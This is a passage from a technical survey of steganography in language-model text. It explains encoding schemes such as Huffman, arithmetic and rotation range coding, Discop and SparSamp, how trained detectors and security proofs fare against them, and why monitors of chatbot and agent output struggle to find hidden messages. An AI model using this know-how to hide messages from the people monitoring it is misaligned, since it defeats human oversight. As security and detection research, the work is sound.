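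She divides the range from 0.7 to 0.9 in the same way for the next word. If the model gives "of" a probability of 0.6 and "again" and "when" 0.2 each, "again" covers the range from 0.82 to 0.86. Her number is in that range, so the text becomes "The train was full again". Bob divides the line the same way and finds the same range. Every number in it starts with the bits 1101, so he has recovered four bits from two words. Each further word narrows the range and reveals more bits.

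A random payload is equally likely to land anywhere on the line, so it lands in the stretch for "late" 70 percent of the time. Each word therefore keeps the probability the model gave it, and the average number of payload bits hidden per word equals the entropy of the model's distribution, which is 1.16 bits for the first of these words.

Ziegler and colleagues compared the three methods by having GPT-2 continue news articles. Arithmetic coding stayed closest to the model's distribution at every rate between one and five bits per word. When they left the model's probabilities unchanged, its divergence was about 0.00000006 bits (measured from stego to cover, the reverse of the direction used above). This divergence comes largely from rounding. Yan and Murawaki illustrate this with a 16-bit payload, which can take 65,536 values. A word with a probability of 0.65 should get 42,598.4 of them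 but has to get a whole number, 42,599. The error is negligible for the first word but becomes noticeable as the range narrows. Some later schemes, including Yan and Murawaki's own, remove it.

Human readers ranked the methods differently. Ziegler and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each sentence was a likely continuation of the article. Huffman coding did slightly better than arithmetic coding, but the difference was not statistically significant. At one bit per word, both did about as well as the real next sentence. As with CoverTweet, text that satisfies human readers can still be statistically abnormal. Arithmetic coding produced its most convincing sentences at a temperature of 0.4, but its lowest divergence at a temperature of 1 and about four bits per word. How much the lower temperature would help a detector depends on the reference distribution. If the operator's clean text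 also uses a temperature of 0.4, coding from that distribution adds no distortion.

Some senders may accept distortion in exchange for more capacity. *OD-Stega* (Huang, Just and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a given KL divergence from the model's distribution, the replacement distribution with the highest entropy is the model's own at a higher temperature. Alice can therefore choose how much risk to take based on how capable she thinks Eve is.

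### What Bob needs, and what Eve can do with it

With Huffman or arithmetic coding, Bob needs the same model, prompt, sampling settings and key as Alice, not just a table of words. All the frequencies above assume an encrypted payload, in which 0 and 1 are equally common. Unencrypted English text would break that assumption because every eighth bit is 0 in the usual ASCII encoding.

Both sides must also feed the model exactly the same tokens, as *HiTMS* (2026) points out, because each distribution depends on everything before it. In an example from Huang and colleagues, Alice's program may write "mountain" as two tokens, "mount" and "ain", while Bob's software reads it as a single token and decodes the wrong bits. Alice has the same software, so she can check for this before sending. In OD-Stega, she puts a few throwaway bits in front of the payload and tries different values until the text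 decodes correctly. A hosted model can also return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt, which Yan and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

Eve may have the model and the prompt and lack only the key. She can then run Bob's decoding on any text, though she can't decrypt the result. That is enough to detect a message hidden with Huffman coding. In the example where "late" has probability 0.7, the first decoded bit is 0 for 70 percent of clean texts but only 50 percent of stego texts. As in the chi-square attack on images, a result that looks perfectly random is suspicious. Arithmetic coding defeats this test because clean text sampled from the model also decodes to random-looking bits.

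Without the model or the prompt, Eve cannot calculate what the frequencies should be at each word. She has to learn from examples how stego text differs from clean text, which is how most published text detectors work.

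## How well do trained detectors find messages in sampled text?

Researchers borrowed the basic method of text steganalysis from image steganalysis. They train a program on labelled cover texts and stego texts to separate the two. As in image steganalysis, they began with hand-designed statistics and moved to neural networks that learn their own. Published accuracies now reach 99 percent. But in most of these tests, people wrote the cover texts and a language model wrote the stego texts, so a detector can score well just by recognising machine writing.

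### Perplexity and the first neural networks

Early detectors for edited text searched for the traces of one particular method, such as synonyms that fit their context poorly. Generated text has no substituted words to find, so Eve can test its perplexity instead. For a text of N tokens, where the model gives each token xᵢ a probability p(xᵢ) based on the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ)).

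Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. To use perplexity as a test, Eve computes it for many clean texts and flags a suspect text if its perplexity falls outside their usual range.

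In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this reveals. They trained copies of GPT-2 on film reviews, news and tweets, then used them to produce stego text with Huffman coding, arithmetic coding and adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG). ADG improves on the fixed bins of earlier schemes by regrouping the vocabulary at every step so that each group has nearly the same total probability. The payload determines the group, and the program samples a word from it.

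Sentences from human film reviews had an average perplexity of 254. The average was 262 for arithmetic coding and 256 for ADG, so a perplexity test can barely distinguish either from human text. Huffman-coded text averaged only 119. It was much more predictable than the reviews, probably because the program chooses only from the most likely words at each step. But clean text sampled at a low temperature is also unusually predictable, so low perplexity doesn't prove that a text contains a hidden message.

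Neural networks can use more information about a text than an average. FCN, a detector from 2019, represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. One layer combines the embeddings to measure how the words in the text relate to each other, and an output unit turns the result into a score for the whole text. TS-RNN, from the same year, reads the text once from the start and once from the end, keeping a running summary each time. Its designers reasoned that a payload distorts the probability of each word given the words before it, and that a network that follows the sequence could learn to detect the distortion.

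Later detectors mostly started from BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words in large amounts of text. BERT's embedding of a word depends on the sentence around it, and a small classifier uses these embeddings to predict whether the text hides a message. *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* (2021) found that even simple recurrent networks detected stego text better when they had first learned to model ordinary language than when they started from random settings.

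### Detectors built on large language models

Bai and colleagues prompted a language model with the suspect text and a question about whether it was steganographic, and took the model's next words as the answer. Before fine-tuning, Llama-7B was only 53 or 54 percent accurate on film reviews. They then fine-tuned it on 12,000 labelled sentences per experiment using LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small matrices alongside it. These matrices had 4.2 million parameters, or 0.06 percent of the model's total.

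In *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with a "classification mode" that omits the task description and runs the model over the text only once. A final layer then converts the model's internal representation into the probability that the text is stego. The two modes were about equally accurate, but training took 14 minutes in classification mode and 29 when the model wrote its answer. The size of the added matrices mattered more than the choice between Llama 2 and Llama 3. On one difficult mixture of stego texts, larger matrices raised the accuracy of Llama 2's written answers from 58 to 67 percent.

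The 2025 detector in *STLC-KG*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, also checks whether the text makes sense. One example in the paper is a sentence in which Steve Jobs presents new technology at the iPhone 5 launch, which took place after his death. The detector looks up the text's words in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts and associations, and builds a network of related concepts. A neural network analyses these relations while a six-billion-parameter language model analyses the wording. Adding the database raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

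Of the 60 text detectors that Yan and colleagues reviewed, only five can use a large language model as their base. The other 55 rely on BERT and its relatives or on older kinds of network. FCN, a detector from 2019, is still among the five that designers of hiding methods most often use to test their work, so a claim that a new method escapes detection may rest on an old detector. The test material is old too. In the survey, 46 detectors were tested on a collection of tweets from 2009 and 43 on film reviews from 2011.

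### Accuracy and distortion

The studies by Tang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both give embedding rates, which makes their results easier to compare. Tang and colleagues tested two hiding methods. VAE-Stega trains its own text generator on film reviews, tweets or news and hides five bits per word. LLsM uses a large language model fine-tuned on text written by GPT-4 and hides one or two bits per word. Wang and colleagues generated film reviews, tweets and news with GPT-2. The ranges below cover results across text collections or, for LLsM, across settings of the method.

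| Hiding method | Bits per word | Accuracy of FCN | Accuracy of the new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-Stega, Huffman coding | 5 | 58–74% | 94–99% |
| VAE-Stega, arithmetic coding | 5 | 53–58% | 92–98% |
| GPT-2, arithmetic coding | 3.5–3.9 | 64–66% | 77–86% |
| GPT-2, ADG | 3.5–3.9 | 64–65% | 77–84% |
| LLsM | 2 | 51–60% | 73–83% |
| LLsM | 1 | 52–55% | 69–75% |

The newer detectors are much more accurate than FCN, which is close to guessing in several rows. Their accuracy falls as the texts carry less hidden data. The lower embedding rate can't fully explain that drop, because the text generator changes as well, and a better generator writes text that is harder to tell from a person's. Tang and colleagues don't say who wrote the cover texts for LLsM. If GPT-4 did, the detectors in those rows had to tell one model's writing from another's, which would be harder than telling a model's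 writing from a person's.

Bai and colleagues held the generator constant. They report no embedding rates, but they used the same GPT-2 model for all three hiding methods on each collection. These are their accuracies on film reviews, with human sentences as covers:

| Detector | Huffman coding | Arithmetic coding | ADG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 81% | 73% | 73% |
| TS-RNN | 81% | 72% | 72% |
| ChatGPT, shown 32 labelled examples | 66% | 67% | 70% |
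| Llama, fine-tuned | 91% | 89% | 89% |

The detectors FCN and TS-RNN lose eight or nine percentage points of accuracy when the hiding method distorts word frequencies less than Huffman coding does, while the fine-tuned Llama detector loses only two. On tweets, which averaged about ten tokens, the Llama detector's accuracy was between 78 and 82 percent.

The fine-tuned models were much more accurate on longer texts. They correctly classified fewer than 80 percent of texts under 10 tokens, at least 90 percent of texts over 20 tokens, and every text over 70 tokens. Most of the detector's errors were on short, fluent sentences. It also classified the genuine tweet "Yay" as stego, though a single word probably offers little evidence either way.

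### Human covers and model covers

The fine-tuned Llama's accuracy levels off at 89 percent as the distortion from the payload approaches zero. If it were detecting that distortion, its accuracy should approach 50 percent. Bai and colleagues unintentionally ran an even clearer test with Discop, a hiding scheme that leaves the model's next-token distribution unchanged. A general-purpose version of their detector caught 76 percent of Discop texts and flagged 5 percent of human film reviews, for an accuracy of 85.4 percent.

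No test of the wording can separate Discop's output from clean text by the same model, so a detector that flags 76 percent of Discop texts should also flag about 76 percent of the model's clean texts. The detector has learned to tell GPT-2's text from human writing. That can be useful, but the score doesn't measure whether it can detect a hidden message.

The same problem affects the fact-checking detector. Wang and colleagues attribute mistakes such as the Steve Jobs sentence to the random secret bits that steer the choice of words. But ordinary sampling also depends on random numbers, and GPT-2 makes plenty of factual mistakes with no payload. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations because their covers came from collections of human writing. One result does suggest that the detectors also learn something about the hiding method. When they mixed arithmetic-coded and ADG texts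 in one data set, accuracy fell by between 4 and 10 percentage points compared with testing each method separately. Mixing the texts should have made little difference to a detector that only recognised GPT-2's writing.

Subject matter can also reveal stego text. *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (2021) reports that GPT-2's stego texts were excessively easy for detectors to tell from real news articles. This was probably because GPT-2 was trained on web pages, which read differently from news, so the researchers switched to a collection of web text for their own tests. The image benchmark that compared generated pictures with real photographs had the same weakness.

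Human covers can be the right choice. If Alice posts on a forum where everyone else writes their own messages, machine writing is itself suspicious, and Eve may not care whether she has detected the payload or the generator. Yan and colleagues make a related criticism of hiding schemes, that text matching a language model's distribution may still seem unnatural to human readers. But someone who monitors a chatbot or an AI agent reads only machine-written text, so a detector of machine writing would flag most of it. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), a study of defences against hidden messages in model output, makes the same distinction and warns that success at separating human from machine text does not carry over to finding hidden messages in machine text.

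Huang and colleagues ran the more relevant comparison, using ordinary samples from the same model, Llama 2, as covers. Most texts were 25 tokens long. Their scheme, OD-Stega, has a setting, C, that limits the KL divergence of each next-token distribution from the model's own to C times the entropy, so C = 0 means no deliberate distortion. At C = 0, a Llama-based detector of the kind Bai and colleagues built was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Yan and Murawaki likewise found that fine-tuned BERT-type detectors scored around 50 percent against their own distortion-free scheme.

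Detection improved as C rose. When C was below 0.01, FCN, a BERT-based detector and the Llama-based detector each misclassified more than half of the stego texts as clean. Alice could hide up to 20 percent more at 0.01 than without distortion, and in some cases up to 55 percent more at 0.05, but at 0.05 the detectors caught many more of her texts. FCN seemed to catch about as many stego texts as the other detectors, but partly because it flagged far more clean texts too. The pattern was similar, with a slight shift, with 100 tokens instead of 25. So when the covers come from the same model as the stego texts, detectors respond to distortion and fail when there is none.

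### Hiding one text inside another by rank

Some methods distort the model's choices enough to leave evidence even among machine-written texts. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes one that hides a readable text inside another with the same number of tokens. Alice runs a language model over her secret text and records each token's rank, its position in the model's list from most to least likely. She then gives the model a secret prompt on a different subject and generates a new text, choosing at each step the token with the recorded rank.

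In their example, the secret text begins "The current government has repeatedly failed", and the ranks of its words are 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. Choosing words with the same ranks after a secret prompt about roast boar produces "How lovely served with sweet roasted". Bob has the prompt and the model, so he can recover the ranks from the recipe and use them to rebuild the political text.

For comparison with real writing, Norelli and Bronstein took 1,000 Reddit posts newer than their model, Llama 3 8B, and cut each to 85 tokens. They chose three posts as secret texts, one of average probability, one unusually probable and one unusually improbable, and hid each in 100 generated texts. The probabilities of the generated texts all lay within the range of the real posts. But most generated texts were less probable than the post they concealed, so someone who has both can usually identify the original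 by choosing the one to which a language model assigns the higher probability. This works even with a different model, Phi-3, but not always, because some prompts produced texts about as probable as the original.

Eve normally sees only one of the two texts, so she can't make this comparison. Since the total probabilities of encoded texts fall within the range for real posts, a threshold would miss many encoded texts or flag many real posts. The reason for the drop in probability is a more useful clue. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability above 95 percent. In an encoded text, the next word is "Caesar" only if the secret text has a rank-1 token at that point, and in a news article the two researchers analysed, only about 40 percent of tokens had rank 1.

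This is a more severe form of the weakness that Huffman coding has at near-certain positions. In twenty such positions, clean text from the model should contain the expected word about 19 times, and encoded text only about 8 times. A detector that counted how often the expected word appears at these positions should do much better than one that uses the probability of the whole text. Eve would need a similar model and enough context in the text to recognise the near-certain positions without the secret prompt.

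### New topics and new hiding methods

Detectors for text also lose accuracy when the test material differs from the training material, as image detectors do under cover-source mismatch. Bai and colleagues trained their general-purpose detector on film reviews with arithmetic coding and on tweets with Huffman coding. They then tested it on collections it had not trained on. The results for arithmetic coding were:

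| Test collection | Stego texts caught | Clean texts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aclimdb (film reviews) | 92.0% | 3.3% | 94.4% |
| News | 74.4% | 12.4% | 81.0% |
| Commonsense | 71.0% | 22.5% | 74.3% |

The detector did best on Aclimdb, which consists of film reviews, as did its training data. On news, its accuracy was about 6.5 percentage points lower than that of a Llama detector trained on news. It still beat the older neural networks, which reached at most 71 percent even when trained on news. The false positive rate varied more than the accuracy did. The same trained detector flagged one clean text in 30 in one collection and more than one in five in another.

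In separate experiments, switching between arithmetic coding and ADG barely reduced the Llama detector's performance, while switching between text collections reduced it considerably. We would expect this if the detector recognises how GPT-2 writes about a subject, since GPT-2 wrote the stego text in every case, but also if the two methods leave similar traces. These results alone therefore don't show what the detector recognises.

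Detection accuracy also varies in *TI-StegoAlign* (2026), which presents a hiding method and compares how well several detectors find it and its competitors. Average detector accuracy was 9.37 percentage points lower for the new method than for its strongest competitor on film reviews, but only 0.66 points lower on tweets. The difference also depended on the detector. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the text collection, hiding method and detector used.

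### When hidden messages are rare

Nearly all these tests used balanced sets, although stego texts are presumably rare in real traffic. If π is the share of texts that carry a payload, d the share of stego texts that the detector catches and f the share of clean texts that it flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

A detector that catches 99 percent of stego texts and flags 1 percent of clean ones would be better than almost any result above. But if one text in 100,000 carries a hidden message, only about one in 1,000 of its alarms would be correct. Among ten million texts, it would catch 99 of the 100 stego texts and also flag 99,999 of the 9,999,900 clean ones.

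At the error rates Bai and colleagues measured on news, about one alarm in 17,000 would be correct. Those false positives are news sentences written by humans. The detector would presumably flag far more sentences in a stream of GPT-2 text with no hidden messages.

Lowering the false positive rate helps much more than catching the last few stego texts. A perfect detection rate would change the one-in-1,000 figure by only about 1 percent, while a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would make about half of all alarms correct. But a test with 1,000 clean texts can't establish a rate that low. Even if the detector flags none of them, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000 would take roughly 300,000 clean texts with no false alarms.

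*Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* was an early attempt to deal with covers that outnumber stego texts, using the pre-training described above, but its detectors still performed best on balanced data. How much false alarms matter also depends on how people use the detector's results. *STEGOGUARD-LM* considers a defence that rewrites suspicious text, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary rewrite. That may be tolerable for a chatbot's answers, but falsely accusing thousands of people of secret communication would not be.

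Eve can also wait for several alarms about the same sender. In the example, the detection rate is 99 times the false positive rate, so each alarm multiplies the odds that the sender is hiding messages by 99. If one sender in 100,000 hides messages, and does so in every text, those odds are about 1 to 1,000 after one alarm, 1 to 10 after two, and 10 to 1 after three. This explains why batches of 100 tweets exposed senders whose single tweets looked ordinary.

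The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes on different texts are independent. If the detector mistakes a certain style for a payload, it will repeatedly flag anyone who writes in that style, and each new flag adds little evidence. The same applies to a language model whose clean text differs from the covers in the training set, since the detector may flag nearly all of that model's text.

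## What does a proof of secure steganography guarantee?

When Huang and colleagues compared stego texts with ordinary samples from the same model, their detectors beat guessing only if the hiding method had distorted the model's probabilities. An experiment like this covers only the detectors tested, and a better one might still succeed. A security proof covers every detector in a given class, including those nobody has built yet. The strength of that guarantee depends on what the proof counts as clean text, what it assumes Eve knows, and how much computing it assumes she can do.

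### Cachin's bound

Cachin presented his model in 1998 and published the journal version in 2004. He calls a scheme ε-secure if D(C‖S), the KL divergence of cover text from stego text, is at most ε, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. Eve may know both distributions exactly and have unlimited computing power, but she doesn't have the key.

A detector sorts texts into two piles, "alarm" and "no alarm", and sorting can't make two distributions easier to tell apart than they already were. Let α be the false positive rate and β the miss rate. Clean text triggers an alarm with probability α and stego text with probability 1 − β, so the divergence between the piles is at most the divergence between the texts:

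α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D(C‖S).

Suppose Eve tolerates no false alarms. Then α is 0, the first term vanishes, and the second becomes log₂(1/β). Writing D for D(C‖S), this gives

β ≥ 2^(−D).

If the divergence is one bit and Eve allows no false alarms, she misses at least half of the stego texts. For example, the clean program might choose evenly among 1,000 texts, while Alice's program chooses evenly among those and 1,000 others. Eve can raise the alarm only on the 1,000 extra texts, so she misses exactly half. Usually she misses far more than this minimum. If clean sampling could produce every text that Alice might send, any alarm could be false, so Eve has to let every text through.

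The Huffman code for "late", "full" and "early" had a divergence of 0.143 bits per token. Over 20 such tokens, the total divergence D is 2.86 bits, so a detector with no false alarms must miss at least 14 percent of stego texts. Over 100 tokens, this guaranteed minimum falls to about one in 20,000, which is practically no protection.

The full inequality also covers detectors that make some false alarms. If a whole text has a divergence of 0.01 bits and Eve accepts false alarms on 1 percent of clean texts, she can catch at most about 2.7 percent of stego texts. If she judges 100 independent texts from Alice together, the divergences add up to one bit and the ceiling rises to about 53 percent. When D is zero, 1 − β must equal α, so a detector flags stego texts exactly as often as clean ones.

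### The warden's game

Alice and Bob rarely have enough shared secret randomness for perfect security. They typically share a short key, say 256 bits, and use a pseudorandom generator to stretch it into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. A 256-bit key can produce at most 2^256 sequences, so if Eve had unlimited computing power, she could try every key and check whether one fits the text. No real computer could do this, so a definition of security can limit Eve to a feasible amount of computation.

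Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, define security through a game. Eve may draw as much clean text as she likes, continuing from any conversation history. She then gets access to a box that contains either Alice's encoder, with a secret key, or a program that ignores the payload and returns clean text of the same length. She chooses the payloads and histories herself, queries the box repeatedly, and finally guesses which one it is. Her advantage is

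|P(she answers "encoder" when it is the encoder) − P(she answers "encoder" when it is the clean program)|.

If both cases are equally likely, a warden with an advantage of 0.02 is right 51 percent of the time. A scheme is secure if every efficient warden's advantage is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the key length *n* grows.

In the game, Eve has less computing power than in Cachin's model, but she can do more than judge a text she receives. She can choose the hidden message and compare as many outputs as she has time for. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) applies the definition to language models and assumes that she also knows the model, the tokenizer and every public setting of the scheme.

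### Rejection sampling

Hopper and colleagues showed that such schemes exist by proving that a known method, rejection sampling, is secure. Alice and Bob agree on a rule that labels every possible continuation 0 or 1. To send a 1, Alice draws continuations from the channel until she gets one labelled 1, then sends it, and Bob uses the same rule to read the label.

In the original train sentence, "late" had probability 1/2 and "full" and "early" had 1/4 each. Alice and Bob can label "late" 0 and the other two words 1. An encrypted bit is 0 half the time, so "late" appears half the time. When the bit is 1, "full" and "early" are equally likely, so each appears a quarter of the time, and all three words keep their original frequencies.

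Most distributions don't divide into exact halves, and Alice may not know the probabilities. A keyed pseudorandom function can supply the labels instead, with a fresh set for every position. Each label then looks like a random bit, independent of the words, to anyone without the key.

The frequencies are then exact if Alice draws at most twice and sends the second continuation whatever its label. The 2002 construction allows as many draws as the key has bits. The paper states that the output still matches the channel exactly, but repeated draws make likely words appear too rarely. If three continuations have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first would appear only about 37 percent of the time. Stopping after two draws removes this distortion, but Alice would then send the wrong bit about a third of the time in this example, so she needs an error-correcting code.

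The security proof turns any successful warden into an attack on the keyed function. Hopper and colleagues conclude that secure steganography exists if and only if one-way functions do. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and ordinary encryption also depends on them. The result also assumes that Alice can return to the same point in a conversation and draw again independently. A language model can do this, though Hopper and colleagues warn that a human source may be unable to.

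Rejection sampling is slow, though, because hiding *n* bits in one continuation takes about 2^*n* draws. The guarantee also requires every continuation to have a probability below one half. Ordinary text often breaks that condition; for example, "coli" usually follows "Escherichia". In *Meteor*, Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues (2021) name such requirements and the lack of samplers for realistic text as the main reasons earlier schemes never became practical.

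### Putting the message into the random number

Language models supply explicit probabilities, so Alice no longer has to draw samples and discard them. An ordinary sampling program divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, with lengths proportional to the tokens' probabilities. It then generates a random number *r* between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose segment contains *r*. Because *r* doesn't depend on the model, Alice can replace *r* with any other number that is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line.

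Encrypted bits written after a binary point are such a number, and arithmetic coding uses them directly. Newer schemes often add the message to a pseudorandom number that Bob can also generate:

*r′* = (*r* + *m*) mod 1,

where *m* is the message written as a fraction and "mod 1" means that the sum wraps around at 1. Spin the hand of a clock at random, then move it forward three hours. Its final position is just as random as before, whatever the reason for choosing three. In the same way, *r′* is uniform for every message, and each token keeps its original probability. Bob knows *r* and sees which token came out, so he can work backwards to *m*. Eve doesn't know *r*, and the token alone tells her nothing about whether anyone added a message.

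The divergence of the whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each position, so it is zero if the substitution is exact at each token, given all the text before it. If a pseudorandom generator replaces true randomness, the security becomes computational, meaning that Eve could detect a difference only by breaking the generator.

The difficulty is decoding. Several messages can lead to the same token, and schemes differ mainly in how they deal with this.

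### Minimum entropy coupling

Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, found a mathematical form that all perfectly secure schemes share. A coupling is a joint distribution of two variables that leaves each variable's own distribution unchanged. Here is one for an encrypted bit and the next word, with "late" at 0.7, "full" at 0.2 and "early" at 0.1:

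| Encrypted bit | late | full | early | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

If the bit is 0, Alice always writes "late". If it is 1, she writes "late" 40 percent of the time, "full" 40 percent and "early" 20 percent. The bottom row is still the model's distribution, so Eve sees nothing unusual. If Bob sees "full" or "early", he knows that the bit was 1. If he sees "late", he knows only that the bit was 0 with probability 5/7.

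Every coupling gives a perfectly secure encoder, and every perfectly secure encoder comes from a coupling. How much Bob learns depends on the table. With X for the payload and W for the word, the information he gains is

H(X) + H(W) − H(X, W).

The totals fix the first two terms, so the best table is the one with the lowest joint entropy. In this example, that is the table above, which gives 1 + 1.157 − 1.761, or about 0.40 bits. A table with 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05 in both rows is just as secure, but Bob learns nothing from it.

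iMEC, a scheme by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, couples part of the payload with each token. After every token, Bob updates the probabilities of the possible payload values until one is nearly certain, so he occasionally decodes a wrong bit. Finding the best coupling is computationally hard in general. According to *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), the best available algorithm is guaranteed only to come within one bit of the minimum entropy, so the scheme still loses some capacity.

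### Discop, SparSamp and rotation range coding

*Discop* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) encodes the message in the choice between rotated copies of the same distribution. To hide one bit, Alice uses *r* for a 0 and *r* + 0.5, wrapped around at 1, for a 1. In the original train sentence, "late" covers 0 to 0.5, "full" covers 0.5 to 0.75 and "early" covers 0.75 to 1. If *r* is 0.2, Alice uses 0.2 for a 0, which produces "late", and 0.7 for a 1, which produces "full". Bob also has *r*, so he can tell which bit Alice sent.

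When "late" has probability 0.7, both numbers land on it for 40 percent of the values of *r*, and Alice then hides nothing. Bob can do the same check, so he knows to skip that word. To use more of the distribution, Discop arranges the tokens in a Huffman tree and makes a two-way choice at each fork with a fresh random number. Huffman trees distorted the older schemes' output because the payload alone chose each branch. In Discop, the payload only shifts the random number, so each branch keeps its original probability.

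*SparSamp* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) instead carries the uncertainty over to the next token. In the paper's example, the message is the three bits 111, and four tokens share the line, with a ending at 0.1, b at 0.3, c at 0.6 and d at 1. 111 is 7 in binary, so its fraction is 7/8. Adding an *r* of 0.575 gives 1.45, which wraps around to 0.45 and lands on c. The messages 110 and 000 would also have produced c, but the other five would not.

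For the next token, Alice spaces the three remaining candidates a third apart around the line. The new *r* is 0.754, so the candidates 110, 111 and 000 move to 0.754, 0.087 and 0.421. Under the model's new distribution, these numbers fall on three different tokens, so Bob can identify 111.

Yan and Murawaki start from range coding, a relative of arithmetic coding that treats the whole payload as one integer. In their 16-bit example, the payload 20,219 falls in the first token's interval, from 0 to 42,598.4 out of 65,536. Because payloads are whole numbers, range coding by itself has the same rounding error as arithmetic coding.

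Yan and Murawaki fix this by rotating the number by a fresh pseudorandom amount before every token. If the first rotation is half the range, 20,219 becomes 52,987 and lands on the second token, which covers the stretch up to 62,259.2. Because the rotation can be any fraction of the range, the rotated number is uniform over the whole continuous range, and each token is chosen with exactly its model probability. The program then narrows the range to the chosen token's stretch and repeats. Bob reconstructs the ranges from the tokens, takes the midpoint of the last one, undoes the rotations in reverse order and rounds to the nearest whole number.

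### Why Meteor and ADG fall short of zero

Meteor encrypts the payload again for every token and uses the result as its random number. At a given precision, that number can take only a limited set of values, so the program has to round the model's probabilities. With three binary digits, for example, a probability of 0.65 becomes 5/8 or 6/8. Real programs use many more digits, but according to Ding and colleagues, the published code also cuts off and rescales the distribution before sampling.

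ADG uses the payload to pick a group of tokens, so it preserves the model's distribution only if all groups have exactly the same total probability. For example, three tokens at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 can't be split into equal halves. The closest split puts the first token in a group by itself, which raises its probability to 0.5 and gives a divergence of about 0.03 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the split can be closer but is almost never exact.

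Yan and Murawaki measured these divergences on GPT-2, using 1,000 prompts and a 128-bit payload. Meteor averaged 0.042 bits per token and ADG 0.00016. By Cachin's bound, a detector with no false alarms must miss at least 5 percent of 100-token Meteor texts and about 99 percent of 100-token ADG texts. The bound allows a strong detector for Meteor but doesn't prove that one exists.

Pang and Bai nevertheless describe Meteor as computationally secure. Both assessments can be right, because rounding error shrinks with every extra digit of precision, and a proof for an idealised scheme may not cover a particular program. A tiny divergence may not matter anyway. Range coding without the rotation had an average divergence of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits per token on GPT-2 with high-precision arithmetic. At that rate, Eve would need some 60 trillion tokens to gather one bit of evidence. The rotation makes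 the proof exact, but its effect on word frequencies is too small for any detector to pick up.

### The 2026 detector test

Yan and Murawaki also tested rotation range coding with trained detectors. For each of three language models, GPT-2, OPT-1.3b and Llama-2-7b, they generated 5,000 pairs of texts. One text in each pair carried a hidden message and the other was an ordinary sample of the same length. The prompts were the first ten words of passages from C4, a collection of web text. They fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of its relative RoBERTa on 60 percent of the data, used 20 percent for validation and tested on the rest. These are the accuracies:

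| Detector | GPT-2 | OPT-1.3b | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 49.3% | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 51.1% | 50.1% | 51.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 48.9% | 52.6% | 47.7% |

The two smaller detectors scored between 48 and 51 percent, and the largest had a slightly wider range at both ends. With one or two thousand test texts, chance can move a score by two or three percentage points. Results against SparSamp were similar, at 47.6 to 51.8 percent. Three human judges who read 250 stego and 250 cover texts per model did no better, with accuracies of 46.6 to 50.6 percent.

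The design is strong because the covers come from the same model and have the same length as the texts with hidden messages, so recognizing machine writing doesn't help a detector. But the detectors were trained only lightly. They processed 2,048 texts at a time, so 20 passes over the training set amount to about 60 updates at most. Yan and Murawaki also report no result under the same settings for a scheme with known distortion, such as Huffman coding, so we can't tell from the scores whether these detectors would have found a payload that did leave traces. The main evidence that the scheme is secure is therefore the proof.

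The proof has a gap of its own, which concerns where the text ends. Rotation range coding stops as soon as the payload is complete. Each token narrows the range in proportion to its probability, so a 128-bit payload ends at about the point where

−Σ log₂ p(token)

reaches 128. Yan and Murawaki argue that a detector can't efficiently calculate the chance of stopping at a given point, because that would require internal states or details of the model. But under the usual definition Eve has the model. She can add up these values for any text, and an ordinary sample cut to the same number of tokens would often miss the 128 mark by a wide margin.

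BERT and RoBERTa had no access to the generating model's probabilities, so the experiment didn't test this. Alice can close the gap by continuing to sample normally after the payload ends, as SparSamp does until the model produces an end-of-text token.

### What lies outside the theorem

All of these proofs compare stego text with ordinary output from the same model and prompt. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that the aim is to match normal AI output rather than natural data. If people wrote the clean text in a channel, the relevant comparison is different. Let T be the distribution of that human text, M the model's and S the stego distribution. Yan and Murawaki use the inequality

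d(T, S) ≤ d(T, M) + d(M, S),

where *d* is the total variation distance, which equals the largest advantage that any detector can achieve on a single text. A perfect scheme makes the last term zero and does nothing about the gap between the model and human writers. The detector that caught 76 percent of Discop texts and flagged 5 percent of human reviews had an advantage of 0.71, without contradicting Discop's proof.

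The definition also gives Eve clean text of the same length as the stego text, so it doesn't protect Alice if she starts sending unusually long or frequent messages. Hopper and colleagues allow for timing by attaching a timestamp to every bit in the channel, but the schemes for language models cover only the choice of tokens.

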